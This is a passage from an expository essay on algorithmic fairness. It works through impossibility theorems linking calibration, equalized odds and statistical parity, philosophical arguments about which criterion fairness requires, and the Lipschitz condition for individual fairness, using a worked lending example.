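The lender's equalized-odds policy has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%, so the selection gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 points, which matches the selection rates of 56% and 44%. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, concludes from this equation that equalized odds closes part of the gap between groups whenever the classifier is imperfect but better than chance. The gap closes completely only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier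 approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an example of such a classifier in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. A bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. In each group, it selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. This meets both criteria, but the bank would have done as well by drawing lots. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before relying on statistical parity, which many legal and professional frameworks use because it requires no data on true outcomes.

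Matsui Smola and Smola show that, for any classifier with equal error rates, the smallest possible share of wrong decisions rises gradually as the selection gap closes. For the lender, half of whose applicants would repay, a selection gap of 12 points means at least 20% of decisions are wrong. At 6 points the minimum is 35%, and at zero it is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. They apply the same reasoning to "fair representation learning", which replaces people's records with features meant to hide their group. If the base rates differ, features that hide the group both overall and among people with the same outcome carry no information about the outcome.

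A score can't satisfy both statistical parity and calibration when base rates differ between groups, even if its predictions are perfect. Parity requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores, and so the same average, but calibration requires each group's average to equal its base rate.

Group measures are easier to meet together for decisions than for scores. The lender achieved statistical parity earlier without changing its calibrated scores. It could meet both statistical parity and predictive parity by approving 250 people with a score of 0.9 in each group, which would give both groups a selection rate of 25% and a PPV of 90%. But it would refuse 250 people in A who are as safe as those it approves, and a good borrower would have a 37.5% chance of a loan in A and a 56.25% chance in B.

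### Accuracy and the size of the violations

These theorems establish that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for that. It holds for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it isn't calibrated within each group:

weighted error imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

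They call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). It is 0.09 for the lender's applicants scored 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.25 for those scored 0.5, and averages 0.13 across all applicants. Group A makes up 60% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would default, a difference of 0.2. The budget is therefore 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.026.

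On the left-hand side, miscalibration measures how much outcomes differ between the two groups among people with the same score. It is zero for the lender, so error imbalance accounts for the whole total. The average scores in the table differ by 0.108 between the groups, both for good borrowers and for bad ones. The weight on each gap is the share of applicants with that outcome, multiplied by A's share and B's share among them: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Each gap therefore contributes 0.108 × 0.12 = 0.013, and the two sum to 0.026.

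The proof splits a covariance, which measures how much two things vary together, into two parts. In the example, 30% of all applicants belong to A and would repay, against 25% if group and repayment were unrelated, so their covariance is 0.05. Because the scores are calibrated within groups, the covariance between group and score is also 0.05. Part of it arises because applicants who would repay have higher scores (0.74 on average, against 0.26 for those who wouldn't) and are more often in A. That part is 0.48 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.024, where 0.48 is the difference in average score, 0.2 is the difference in the share belonging to A, and 0.25 is the variance of the outcome. The remaining 0.026 comes from differences in scores between people in different groups who have the same outcome. With perfect scores, the averages would be 1 and 0, and the outcome would account for the full 0.05.

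A change that keeps the mean squared error the same can therefore only move unfairness from one form to another, and a change that increases the error adds to the total unfairness. Better information reduces the total. If the lender could tell which of the people with a score of 0.5 would repay, the mean squared error would fall to 0.0675 and the budget to 0.0135. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

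That is true of the total but not of every part of it. The terms can be positive or negative, so a gap in A's favour among good borrowers can cancel a gap in B's favour among bad ones. The total may therefore be small even when both gaps are large, and a more accurate score can widen the gap that matters most in a particular case. Elzayn and Goldin themselves say that this cancelling is a fact of arithmetic, not an ethical defence.

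The researchers tested the equation on four benchmark datasets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four common types of model with increasing numbers of input features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell about as the equation predicts, while the share from each of its three terms changed. The total had to match the equation, apart from sampling error, because the equation is a mathematical identity.

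In their second, more informative experiment, they applied fairness methods from two software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and a regression of their own that penalized error imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to lose accuracy, which increased the total. On the COMPAS data, penalizing the gap among people who were arrested again reversed the direction of the gap among people who were not.

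### Whether a checklist can certify fairness

The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola holds that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, even when the base rates are equal. This counts against choosing a list of compatible criteria and declaring any classifier that meets them all fair.

Suppose an auditor checks whether two groups have the same average income and whether the same share of each earns more than 50,000. One group is split evenly among incomes of 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, and the other is split evenly between 40,000 and 60,000. The groups pass both checks, but they would fail a check on the share earning less than 30,000. Even if the auditor adds that check, other pairs of groups will pass all three and still have different income distributions.

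In general, with *m* checks, the shares of a group in each income band must satisfy *m* + 1 equations, one for each check and one because the shares add up to 1. If there are at least *m* + 2 bands, a second group can have a different distribution and still pass every check. Data that can take infinitely many values can always be divided into enough bands.

The theorem is correct, but it equates fairness with identical distributions of data in the two groups. This standard is too strict because groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with a loan, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a difference matters "depends on the application". It is also too weak, because a lender that approved people by shoe size would pass every comparison between two groups with the same distribution of shoe sizes, but the people it refused would have good reason to complain.

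A designer who can say which differences matter may need only a short list of checks. The lender uses three scores, so comparing the share of each group at 0.9 and at 0.5 is enough to show whether the groups have the same distribution of scores. Even with richer data, the unchecked difference can shrink quickly as checks are added. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, the best possible criteria left a tenth of the measured difference between groups after two checks on the COMPAS data, 12 on US census incomes and 30 on Californian incomes. However, those criteria were abstract combinations of features found by a computer, which nobody would write into a policy. The theorem still matters as a warning that passing a list of checks is evidence only about the things on the list.

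### Ways round the theorems

**Approximate equality.** Few people insist that two groups' rates match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the context. They find that even when base rates differ moderately, small tolerances leave many models with nearly equal false negative rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values. They confirm this on five real datasets. Limiting the number of positive decisions, such as by fixing the number of loans, can make such models easier to find.

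The lender can use this method too. If it approves all 250 people in B with a score of 0.9 but only 375 of the 500 in A, the true positive rate is 56.25% in both groups, the PPV is 90% in both, and the false positive rates are 9.4% in A and 4.2% in B. All three criteria hold with a tolerance of 6 points, but the lender meets them by refusing 125 safe borrowers in A, which helps no one in B. If it has only 250 loans to give and makes 150 in A and 100 in B, the gap in false positive rates shrinks to 2.1 points because it now refuses nearly everyone, though A's rate is still 2.25 times B's. A tolerance in percentage points is easiest to meet when a classifier makes few positive decisions, so an auditor should also look at the ratio.

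Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerances shrink towards zero. The lender's two gaps in average scores are both 0.108, and by the accounting identity, any other score that is equally accurate and calibrated within groups must have at least one gap that large. The present scores would meet a tolerance of 0.11, but a tolerance of 0.05 would require more accurate scores.

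Equal accuracy is easier to add than equal PPV. Bell and colleagues describe it as part of the same conflict, but their formula allows a further exception. The share of correct decisions in a group is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR), which does not depend on *p* if the false negative and false positive rates equal each other. Both rates are 20% under the lender's equalized-odds policy, so 80% of its decisions are correct in each group.

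**Calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions.** The theorem for scores applies calibration and balance to the same numbers. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. A calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker who sees only the score to make such decisions, as the lending example shows. Suppose a separate scoring company knows each applicant's group and original score, and gives the lender these coarser scores.

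| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 444 people at 0.9 | 333 people at 0.8 |
| Middle score | 306 people at 0.57 | 167 people at 0.5 |
| Bottom score | 250 people at 0.1 | 500 people at 0.1 |

B's top row mixes the 250 people who had scored 0.9 with 83 chosen at random from those who had scored 0.5. A's middle row mixes the 250 who had scored 0.5 with 56 who had scored 0.9. Each new score is the average chance of repayment among the people who share it, so the scores are calibrated within groups. The lender still makes money on anyone scoring above 0.75, so it approves the top row in both groups. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 66.7% and a false positive rate of 11.1%, which is the lender's most profitable equalized-odds point from earlier.

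This result contradicts no theorem, because the average scores of good borrowers still differ between the groups, as do the PPVs, at 90% and 80%. The company achieved it by withholding information, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.139 and cuts the lender's return from 450 to 333. A lender that could see the original scores would have a reason to ignore the new ones. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates generally require departing from the most accurate decisions, even when scores are calibrated.

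**Weaker conditions than calibration.** Base rate tracking requires only that the gap between a group's average score and its base rate be the same for every group. Adding 0.05 to all the lender's scores would break calibration but not base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this condition conflicts with balance too. In the notation used above, a group's average score minus its base rate is

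*x* − *p* × (*x* + 1 − *y*).

Under balance, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. The whole expression can then be the same in both groups only if *p* is too, or if *x* + 1 − *y* is zero, which means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues obtain the same result when the condition compares ratios instead of differences.

A condition called Spanning can be met together with equal error rates even when base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define it as the requirement that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. It rules out, for example, giving everyone a risk score above 25% in a group where 25% reoffend. In one of their examples, two of three people in one group have the outcome, as do two of four in the other. The classifier picks out one of the two people with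 the outcome in each group and nobody else, so its error rates are the same in both groups, and Spanning holds.

This escape is easy because Spanning is such a weak condition. If approval counts as a score of 1 and refusal as 0, any classifier that approves at least one person and refuses at least one in each group satisfies it. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Spanning is only one necessary condition, and that nobody can guarantee it along with equal error rates without knowing the true outcomes. But a lender that approved half of each large group by lottery would come very close to satisfying both. Spanning rules out some gross errors but preserves little of what makes calibration useful to someone reading a score.

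**Outcomes with more than two values.** The theorems above concern yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin describe a case without the conflict, where the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a loan a borrower repays. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly over that range, and everyone in the upper half gets a score of 0.75 and everyone in the lower half 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated. The score is calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same score whatever their group, even though the groups' average outcomes are far apart. This case is rather special, and the conflict returns if a group's proportion of the people at each outcome rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the predictions never exaggerate the differences between outcomes.

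### Conflicting statistics and fairness

Ben Green and Lily Hu argue that none of these results proves that fairness is impossible. A conflict between measures would prove this only if fairness required meeting all of them, and no theorem establishes that it does. Chouldechova, who proved one of the results, likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The theorems still matter despite this objection. If a regulator demanded both predictive parity and equal error rates, the lender couldn't comply, however good its intentions. But the regulator could drop one of the demands after deciding that fairness doesn't require it, or change what happens to people as a result of a decision. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to choose who gets help in staying out of trouble, so a high score brings a benefit instead of a penalty. The same gap in false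 positive rates would then give one group more unneeded help, rather than the additional undeserved prison time it would bring under a sentencing policy.

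## Deciding which group measure fairness requires

Because of the impossibility theorems, a regulator must choose which fairness criterion to drop and needs a reason for that choice. One method is to find a predictor that is plainly fair and rule out any criterion it violates, because a fair predictor meets every requirement of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, applies this method to eleven criteria from the literature and concludes that only calibration within groups may be a requirement of fairness.

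### Coins in two rooms

In Hedden's example, everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and a label on each gives its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B. A predictor forecasts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method would do better on average.

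Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as labeled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads (9 + 1 in room A and 6 + 4 in room B). The base rates are equal, so the theorems don't rule out meeting all the criteria at once, but the predictor still violates ten of them.

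| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
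| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions for each person who gets heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every coin in room A is further from an even chance than any coin in room B, so the predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B. Calibration still holds in both rooms because each score equals the coin's true probability. Predictive parity fails, even though people often defend it with the same argument.

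One might object that predictions alone can't be unfair, since they do nothing to anyone. Hedden replies that people could win or lose money depending on the prediction and the toss, and the predictor still wouldn't treat anyone worse because of their room. A second objection is that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't influence what people's files contain. Hedden grants the difference, but one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. The same violations could also occur without coins, if real borrowers or defendants were randomly assigned to the two rooms and scored by any calibrated program. Even if past injustice had shaped their files, nobody would be worse off because of their room.

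This is a good argument that unequal rates are not unfair in themselves. Hedden allows that they may still be evidence of unfairness, and the example helps explain why. If thousands of people went to the rooms at random, the two rooms would hold nearly identical groups. A large gap between real groups therefore suggests that something connected with group membership is affecting people's scores or outcomes.

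Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups, which seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group. Hedden doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, which may also depend on how the program works internally.

### Predictions from other people's records

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept the argument for coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. You can learn a coin's bias by tossing it 1,000 times, but a court can't release the same defendant over and over to measure their risk of reoffending. COMPAS therefore relies on the records of similar defendants.

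They think this difference matters morally, and illustrate it with two car insurers. One sets a customer's premium from the customer's own driving. The other sets it from the accidents of people of the same age and sex, so the premium depends on how strangers drive. Many philosophers recognise a duty to treat people as individuals, which the second insurer seems to breach. The duty can be overridden, for instance when a doctor needs group statistics to save a patient's life. But Viganò and colleagues suggest that a prediction that overrides it may be fair only if the harm from its errors falls proportionately on different groups, which equalized odds could test.

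The reply leaves room for such a requirement but does not establish one. In a later summary, also called *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) says that the team disputes only the practical relevance of Hedden's argument, not its correctness. Even that objection is doubtful, because in the version with real borrowers in the rooms, the predictions already rely on other people's records. If such predictions wrong people, they wrong everyone in both rooms, and it is hard to see how equal error rates between the rooms would make up for it. Equal rates might matter more between races, but that would be because of the history of those groups, not the source of the data.

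### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject. Its defenders say that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and that a score calibrated for some of these groups will usually be miscalibrated for others.

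Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows the share of people with that score who actually have the outcome, and each cell covers the same number of people.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
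| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily's chance is 80% if we class her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we class her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Another fact about her could change the number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have no agreed solution. A judge who knew only that the score was calibrated by race would think Emily was as risky as a Black man of 20 with the same score, although the chance for his group is 100%.

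Even if scores mean the same thing on average for each race, Hu thinks this is little help, because the judge is deciding about Emily and not about the average white defendant. A method for finding the right group for each person would not help either, because anyone who had one could look up the person's chance directly and would not need calibration. Multicalibration reduces the problem but does not remove it.

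Hu's argument shows that calibration by race can't guarantee that two people with the same score are equally risky. Miscalibration can still do harm, because judges would misjudge the risk for one race if the same score meant different levels of risk for different races. So calibration by race is worth checking, although a score that passes may still mislead a judge about many people. Hu accepts that there could be other reasons to want calibration by race.

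### Calibration in ordinary hiring

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people don't usually expect calibration from a hiring committee. Researchers test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under men's and women's names. If the names make no difference to the response, the researchers conclude that there was no unfair bias at that stage.

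Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex. It finds 194 men qualified, of whom 162 (84%) really are, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are. A test that varied the names on applications would reveal no bias, yet the verdict "qualified" is far more reliable for men. If this isn't unfair in hiring, Lippert-Rasmussen argues, it is hard to see why it would be unfair in sentencing. He considers several differences between the two, such as the use of a computer, the difference between punishing and benefiting, and the role of the state, and finds none decisive. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), his later version of the argument, adds that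 perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

Hedden has a partial answer: the committee gives verdicts, not probabilities, so it violates predictive parity, which the coin example had already ruled out as a requirement. But the committee example can be adapted to use probabilities. Suppose the committee assigns everyone it finds qualified a 69% chance of being qualified, which is accurate for the 260 of them as a whole. That figure is too high for the women and too low for the men, and if the files contain no other relevant information, the committee can correct it only by taking applicants' sex into account.

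Hedden faces the same choice in a variant where the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A predictor can then be calibrated within each room only if it uses the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the predictor do so. That seems harmless for coins, but in the hiring case it would lower a qualified woman's score because other women had been denied experience. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a group's base rate may count against one of its members.

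### Error rates as evidence

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration mainly concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. How to treat them depends on how bad each kind of error is. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court would be unfair if it applied the airport's trade-off to Black defendants and Blackstone's to white ones.

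Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, it is 45/28 = 1.6 for Black defendants and 23/48 = 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman treats this difference as a reason to suspect that the two kinds of error were balanced differently for each group, but not as proof, because the ratio also depends on how risk is distributed in each group. For example, the invented lender counts a default as three times as bad as a repaid loan is good, whoever the borrower is, yet its ratio is 12.5/25 = 0.5 in group A and 4.2/43.75 = 0.1 in group B.

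Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make this a general objection to comparing error rates. According to Hedden, they would look only at people near the cut-off. For example, the least promising woman an employer accepts should be as promising as the least promising man it accepts. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off. Suppose 500 more people from group A applied to the lender, all with a score of 0.1, and the lender refused them all. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 12.5% to 5.9% and its true positive rate from 75% to 69%. Both rates would be closer to group B's, so the lender would look fairer even though its decisions about the original applicants had not changed.

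A gap in error rates is still useful to an auditor who then looks for its cause. Hellman says the data may be biased, or the program may be compounding an earlier injustice. For COMPAS, the auditor would need to check whether police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, which the error rates can't show.

### The complaint of someone wrongly refused

Robert Long goes further than Hellman and argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates give nobody a complaint of unfairness. He imagines a course with two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher grades both sections the same way, and 20% of the Bs in each section are mistakes.

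| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, who is in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that the paper would have received the same grade in section 1, so the higher error rate gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been there. Without such a reason, he can complain about his own wrong grade but not about how his section was treated.

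Long also explains why the complaint is tempting. If an official knew which defendants were safe but had to detain some of them anyway, the fair method would be a lottery with equal chances, which would equalize the false positive rates. But real officials don't know who is safe, so they can't hold such a lottery.

Lippert-Rasmussen finds Long's argument forceful but thinks it also counts against requiring calibration. In the committee example, an unqualified man had the same 10% chance of approval as an unqualified woman, so he has no reason to prefer being a woman. This holds even though a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men were unqualified. If Long's argument succeeds against requiring equal error rates, it also succeeds against requiring calibration, at least when the miscalibration comes from different base rates.

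Both arguments assume that a person could change groups and keep everything else the same. That is reasonable for Filbert, since his section had no effect on his paper. It is less reasonable for race or class, which can affect where people live and what their files contain. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing it. David Gray Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The lender refuses 44% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 25% in group A. If some of them have low scores because their group lives in poorer neighborhoods, they do have a reason to wish they had been born into the other group.

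This is the best case for caring about error rates, but equalizing them is a crude remedy. Under the lender's equalized-odds policy, 95 more good borrowers in group B get loans, but they are chosen by lottery, along with 95 people who default. The policy doesn't make it any easier for those good borrowers to prove that they will repay.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone focus on the quality of the model instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. They are especially concerned about cases where earlier injustice caused the difference. Their reasons depend on a group's real history, so the example of coins in rooms doesn't count against their view. But their test can miss Grant's problem. The lender decides correctly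 for 80% of the applicants in each group, so by that measure its model is equally accurate for both, even though it refuses good borrowers in B more often.

### Base rate tracking and matched pairs

Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires gaps in average scores between groups to match gaps in their base rates. The moral idea is that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, or to treat one as riskier when it isn't. The coin example doesn't count against this criterion, because the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room.

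Eva argues that base rate tracking is a better requirement than calibration, using the example of a program that scores drivers. At one score, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the score is unfavourable to the old. At a higher score, the error favours the old, and the two errors cancel out, so Eva concludes that the program is fair to both age groups. Hu objects that an old driver with the lower score gains nothing from the leniency towards other old drivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether fair treatment must reflect differences in risk at all. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are riskier than others, and many people think this is fair because it ignores the difference.

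Fabian Beigang, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would compare only matched pairs, meaning people from different groups who are alike in every respect except the trait in question. For the lender, suppose the score captures everything relevant about an applicant. Each group then supplies 250 people at each of the three scores, which makes 750 pairs. The lender approves the 250 with a score of 0.9 in each group, and every measure agrees:

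| Matched applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |

Matching has made the base rates equal, so predictive parity and equalized odds no longer conflict. It did so by leaving out 250 of the safest people in A and 250 of the riskiest in B, who account for the whole difference between the groups. Matching is a good way to check whether the lender treats similar applicants differently, but it can't show whether the differences in the groups' scores are themselves unjust. To use it, one must also assume that race or sex can be separated from everything else about a person, which Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny. They argue that if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, a program that rewards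 a mathematics degree is not really ignoring sex.

### What the decision does to people

A prediction can be accurate and still lead to an unfair decision. Beigang's *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats bias in predictions and injustice in the resulting distribution of goods as separate problems with different solutions. The second depends on what each outcome is worth. If *V* is the value of an outcome, a positive decision is better on average when the person's chance of having the predicted outcome is above

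(*V*<sub>TN</sub> − *V*<sub>FP</sub>) / (*V*<sub>TN</sub> − *V*<sub>FP</sub> + *V*<sub>TP</sub> − *V*<sub>FN</sub>).

For the lender, this formula gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Long uses it to argue that fairness means giving each person's interests their proper weight when setting the cut-off. Suppose detaining someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again, and correct decisions count as zero. The cut-off for detention is then 50%. If needless detention did twice as much harm to members of one group, their cut-off would rise to 67%. Long thinks detention before trial may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for them whatever the base rates are.

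Babic and Johnson King, in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, hold that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups, not on the outcomes those groups get. On this view, if an error hurts one group more, a decision-maker who cares equally about both may need a different cut-off for each. Using the same cut-off for both may mean overlooking the extra harm.

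The harm from a false positive also depends on the policy, as in the courts that use risk scores to offer help. Long imagines giving a cash payment to defendants with higher COMPAS scores. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean raising the score Black defendants need to qualify. To bring their rate down to the white rate in ProPublica's data, officials would have to withhold the payment from about 384 of the 805 Black defendants who scored as higher risk but had no new arrest, and from others who did have one. If the payment were meant to help people stay out of trouble, the more serious error would be the false negative, which was more common among white defendants (48%) than Black defendants (28%).

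Whether fairness requires calibration also depends on how a score is used. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) use a definition of wrongful discrimination that involves treating members of a social group worse than others. They find that miscalibrated scores are discriminatory in one of their examples, a recommendation system, but not in another. They conclude that an argument from a single example cannot establish either calibration or equal error rates as a general requirement.

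The lender's cut-off of 0.75 counts only its own gains and losses. If wrongly refusing a good borrower also did that borrower harm equal to 2, and the lender gave this harm full weight, the cut-off would fall to 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. Suppose the harm were greater than 2 in group B, where people have few other lenders, and less than 2 in A. The lender would then have a reason to approve the 250 people in B with a score of 0.5 but not the 250 in A. It would make the same decisions as under statistical parity, but its reason would be the harm to the people it refuses, not that equal selection rates matter in themselves.

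## Measuring fairness between individuals and settling conflicts with group measures

If a lender approves applicants with a score of 0.5 in group B but refuses those with the same score in group A, it gives equally safe applicants different decisions. The lender may have a good reason, but the people it refuses have a complaint that comparing group rates would not reveal. Individual fairness addresses this complaint by requiring that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, partly because they thought statistical parity left individuals unprotected.

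### Equal rates and unfair treatment

Suppose a minority's most talented students go into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. A firm that wants talented people but doesn't know about this difference recruits finance students from both groups at equal rates. It achieves parity but hires the minority's less talented students, because it ignored group membership. Another firm might hire unqualified minority candidates on purpose, so that it can later cite their failure as a reason to hire no more. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version that apparently happens in practice. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates.

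Parity allows all of this because it depends only on the share of each group that gets the positive decision, not on which people get it. Equal opportunity would rule out some of these cases, but it also compares group averages, so it doesn't constrain how any particular pair of applicants is treated.

### The Lipschitz condition

To compare individuals, a designer needs a similarity metric, which is a rule that says how far apart two people are for the purpose of a decision. Write *d*(*x*, *y*) for the distance between *x* and *y*. It is close to 0 for people who are nearly alike and close to 1 for people who are very different. For a decision to approve or refuse, the Lipschitz condition is

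|P(approve *x*) − P(approve *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

In words, two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the people do.

Suppose the distance between two of the lender's applicants is the difference in their scores. People with the same score must then have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. People scored 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 40 percentage points. The lender's single cut-off fails this test because it approves everyone with a score of 0.9 and nobody with a score of 0.5. Approving each person with a probability equal to their score passes, because people scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 then have chances of 90%, 50% and 10%.

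That second rule would lose the lender money. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among permitted rules to the decision-maker, who can pick the one that suits it best. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the chances of approval at scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the lender maximizes

450*a* − 500*b* − 1,950*c*,

where, for example, 450 is the average gain of 0.6 on each of the 750 people scored 0.9. The condition says that *a* and *b* may differ by at most 0.4, and so may *b* and *c*. The best solution is to approve 40% of the people scored 0.9, by lottery, and nobody else. Approving more of them would mean lending to some people scored 0.5 as well, and the lender would lose 50 on those loans for every 45 it gained.

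| Rule | Chance of approval at 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.1 | Selection rate, A / B | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 100% / 0% / 0% | 50% / 25% | 450 |
| Chance equal to score | 90% / 50% / 10% | 60% / 40% | −40 |
| Most profitable permitted rule | 40% / 0% / 0% | 20% / 10% | 180 |

The most profitable permitted rule turns away 450 of the 750 safest applicants and helps nobody else. It is also fair only before the random draw, which is true of random rules in general, according to lecture slides from Duke University. After the draw, one person with a score of 0.9 has a loan and another with the same score does not, and the lender can give no reason for the difference.

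These results depend heavily on the scale of the metric. If the lender multiplied every distance by 2.5, people scored 0.9 and 0.5 would be 1 apart, and the single cut-off would pass. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of the condition that limits the ratio between two people's chances instead of the difference. Under that version, no rule can approve one person for certain and refuse another for certain, however large the finite distance between them. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites a related objection by Johnson and Jordan, who show that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. Sharp limits are easy to apply and hard to manipulate, so ruling them out is a real drawback of the condition.

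### How far apart the groups can end up

Under any rule that ignores group membership, the lender's selection gap comes only from the groups' different numbers of people scored 0.9 and 0.1. Group A has 250 more people scored 0.9 than group B, and B has 250 more scored 0.1, so the gap is 0.25 × (*a* − *c*). The Lipschitz condition limits *a* − *c* to 0.8, so the gap can be at most 0.2. Approving people with a probability equal to their score produces a gap of exactly 0.2.

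Dwork and colleagues prove a general version using the earthmover distance. Picture each group's scores as piles of earth. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one group's piles into the other's, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. Turning A into B means moving a quarter of the group from 0.9 to 0.1, so the distance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The theorem has two parts:

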